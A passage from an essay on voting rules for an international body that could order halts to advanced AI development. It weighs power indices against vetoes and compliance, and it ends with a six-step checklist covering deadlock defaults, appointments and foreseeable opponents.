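| 2 | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31.3% |

With three certain opponents, the body can never impose a halt, although the ordinary index makes it look fairly likely to act. An automatic halt would survive almost a third of the time. A drafter who wants to know whether the body will work can learn more from a rough guess about which states will resist than from an exact index.

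Defenders of the indices still have a good answer on how to divide votes fairly. Today's leading AI countries may not be leading in twenty years, and a treaty that gave them extra votes would be hard to change. Both of the more detailed proposals provide for some change. Scher and colleagues allow the governing council to admit states other than the United States and China, and Forethought describes its first treaty as an interim arrangement. But existing members would have to agree to new terms, and those who benefited from the old ones might refuse.

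Fair votes may also conflict with effectiveness. Five of seven countries could vote for a halt against the wishes of the two where all the advanced training takes place, and those two might ignore it. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China vetoes because they think no agreement can work without both. This is a judgment about compliance, which neither a power index nor the critics' model of legislation includes. The judgment may be right, but the vetoes let either country block a finding about its own companies.

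### An order of checks

The order in which a designer checks these things matters, because an early answer can make later calculations pointless. It would be a waste of effort to calculate how 60 experts share power over an alert before noticing that the Commission may ignore it. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down what happens at every stage if no one agrees.** This includes the time before a finding, a dispute over whether to extend an emergency halt, and a later vote on lifting it. The default can differ between stages, as it does in the American–Chinese draft. If the designer cannot say whether development continues during a deadlock, the voting rule is not finished.

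2. **Trace every way to start, stop or delay a finding.** Appointments count too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China must agree on the head of the technical body, so either can reject a candidate who seems too willing to order pauses. Both must also agree to dismiss the head, which gives that person some independence once in office. Access to evidence is another way to delay. The AI Act's panel can ask for information from a company if a third of its members approve, but the Commission's AI Office may refuse to pass the request on.

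3. **Look for members whose votes never matter and members with a veto.** This requires only the voting rule and no assumptions about behaviour. The designer should repeat the check for plausible changes in membership or investment, such as companies buying all the non-voting equity in the Intelsat-style project.

4. **Decide whether the treaty fixes the consequences of a finding.** If it does, check that enough states would accept them. If the secretariat proposes the terms, work backwards from the final vote, once for a strict secretariat and once for a lenient one. Then ask who can amend the proposal and whether the secretariat would rather table nothing than risk an amendment.

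5. **Calculate the indices.** They are most useful for comparing states that have the same options, especially if votes are unequal. Coleman's measures should come first if the founders consider a wrongful halt and a missed danger unequally bad, with separate calculations for imposing and lifting a halt. A result that changes when votes are no longer independent needs evidence about how the states would really vote.

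6. **Add the positions that one can reasonably foresee.** The designer should try several patterns, with different countries leading in AI and different numbers of states opposed to a halt. If the body fails under only one unlikely pattern, the founders may accept the risk. If two or three predictable opponents are enough to prevent every declaration, they should return to the first step and reconsider the default before adjusting anyone's votes.
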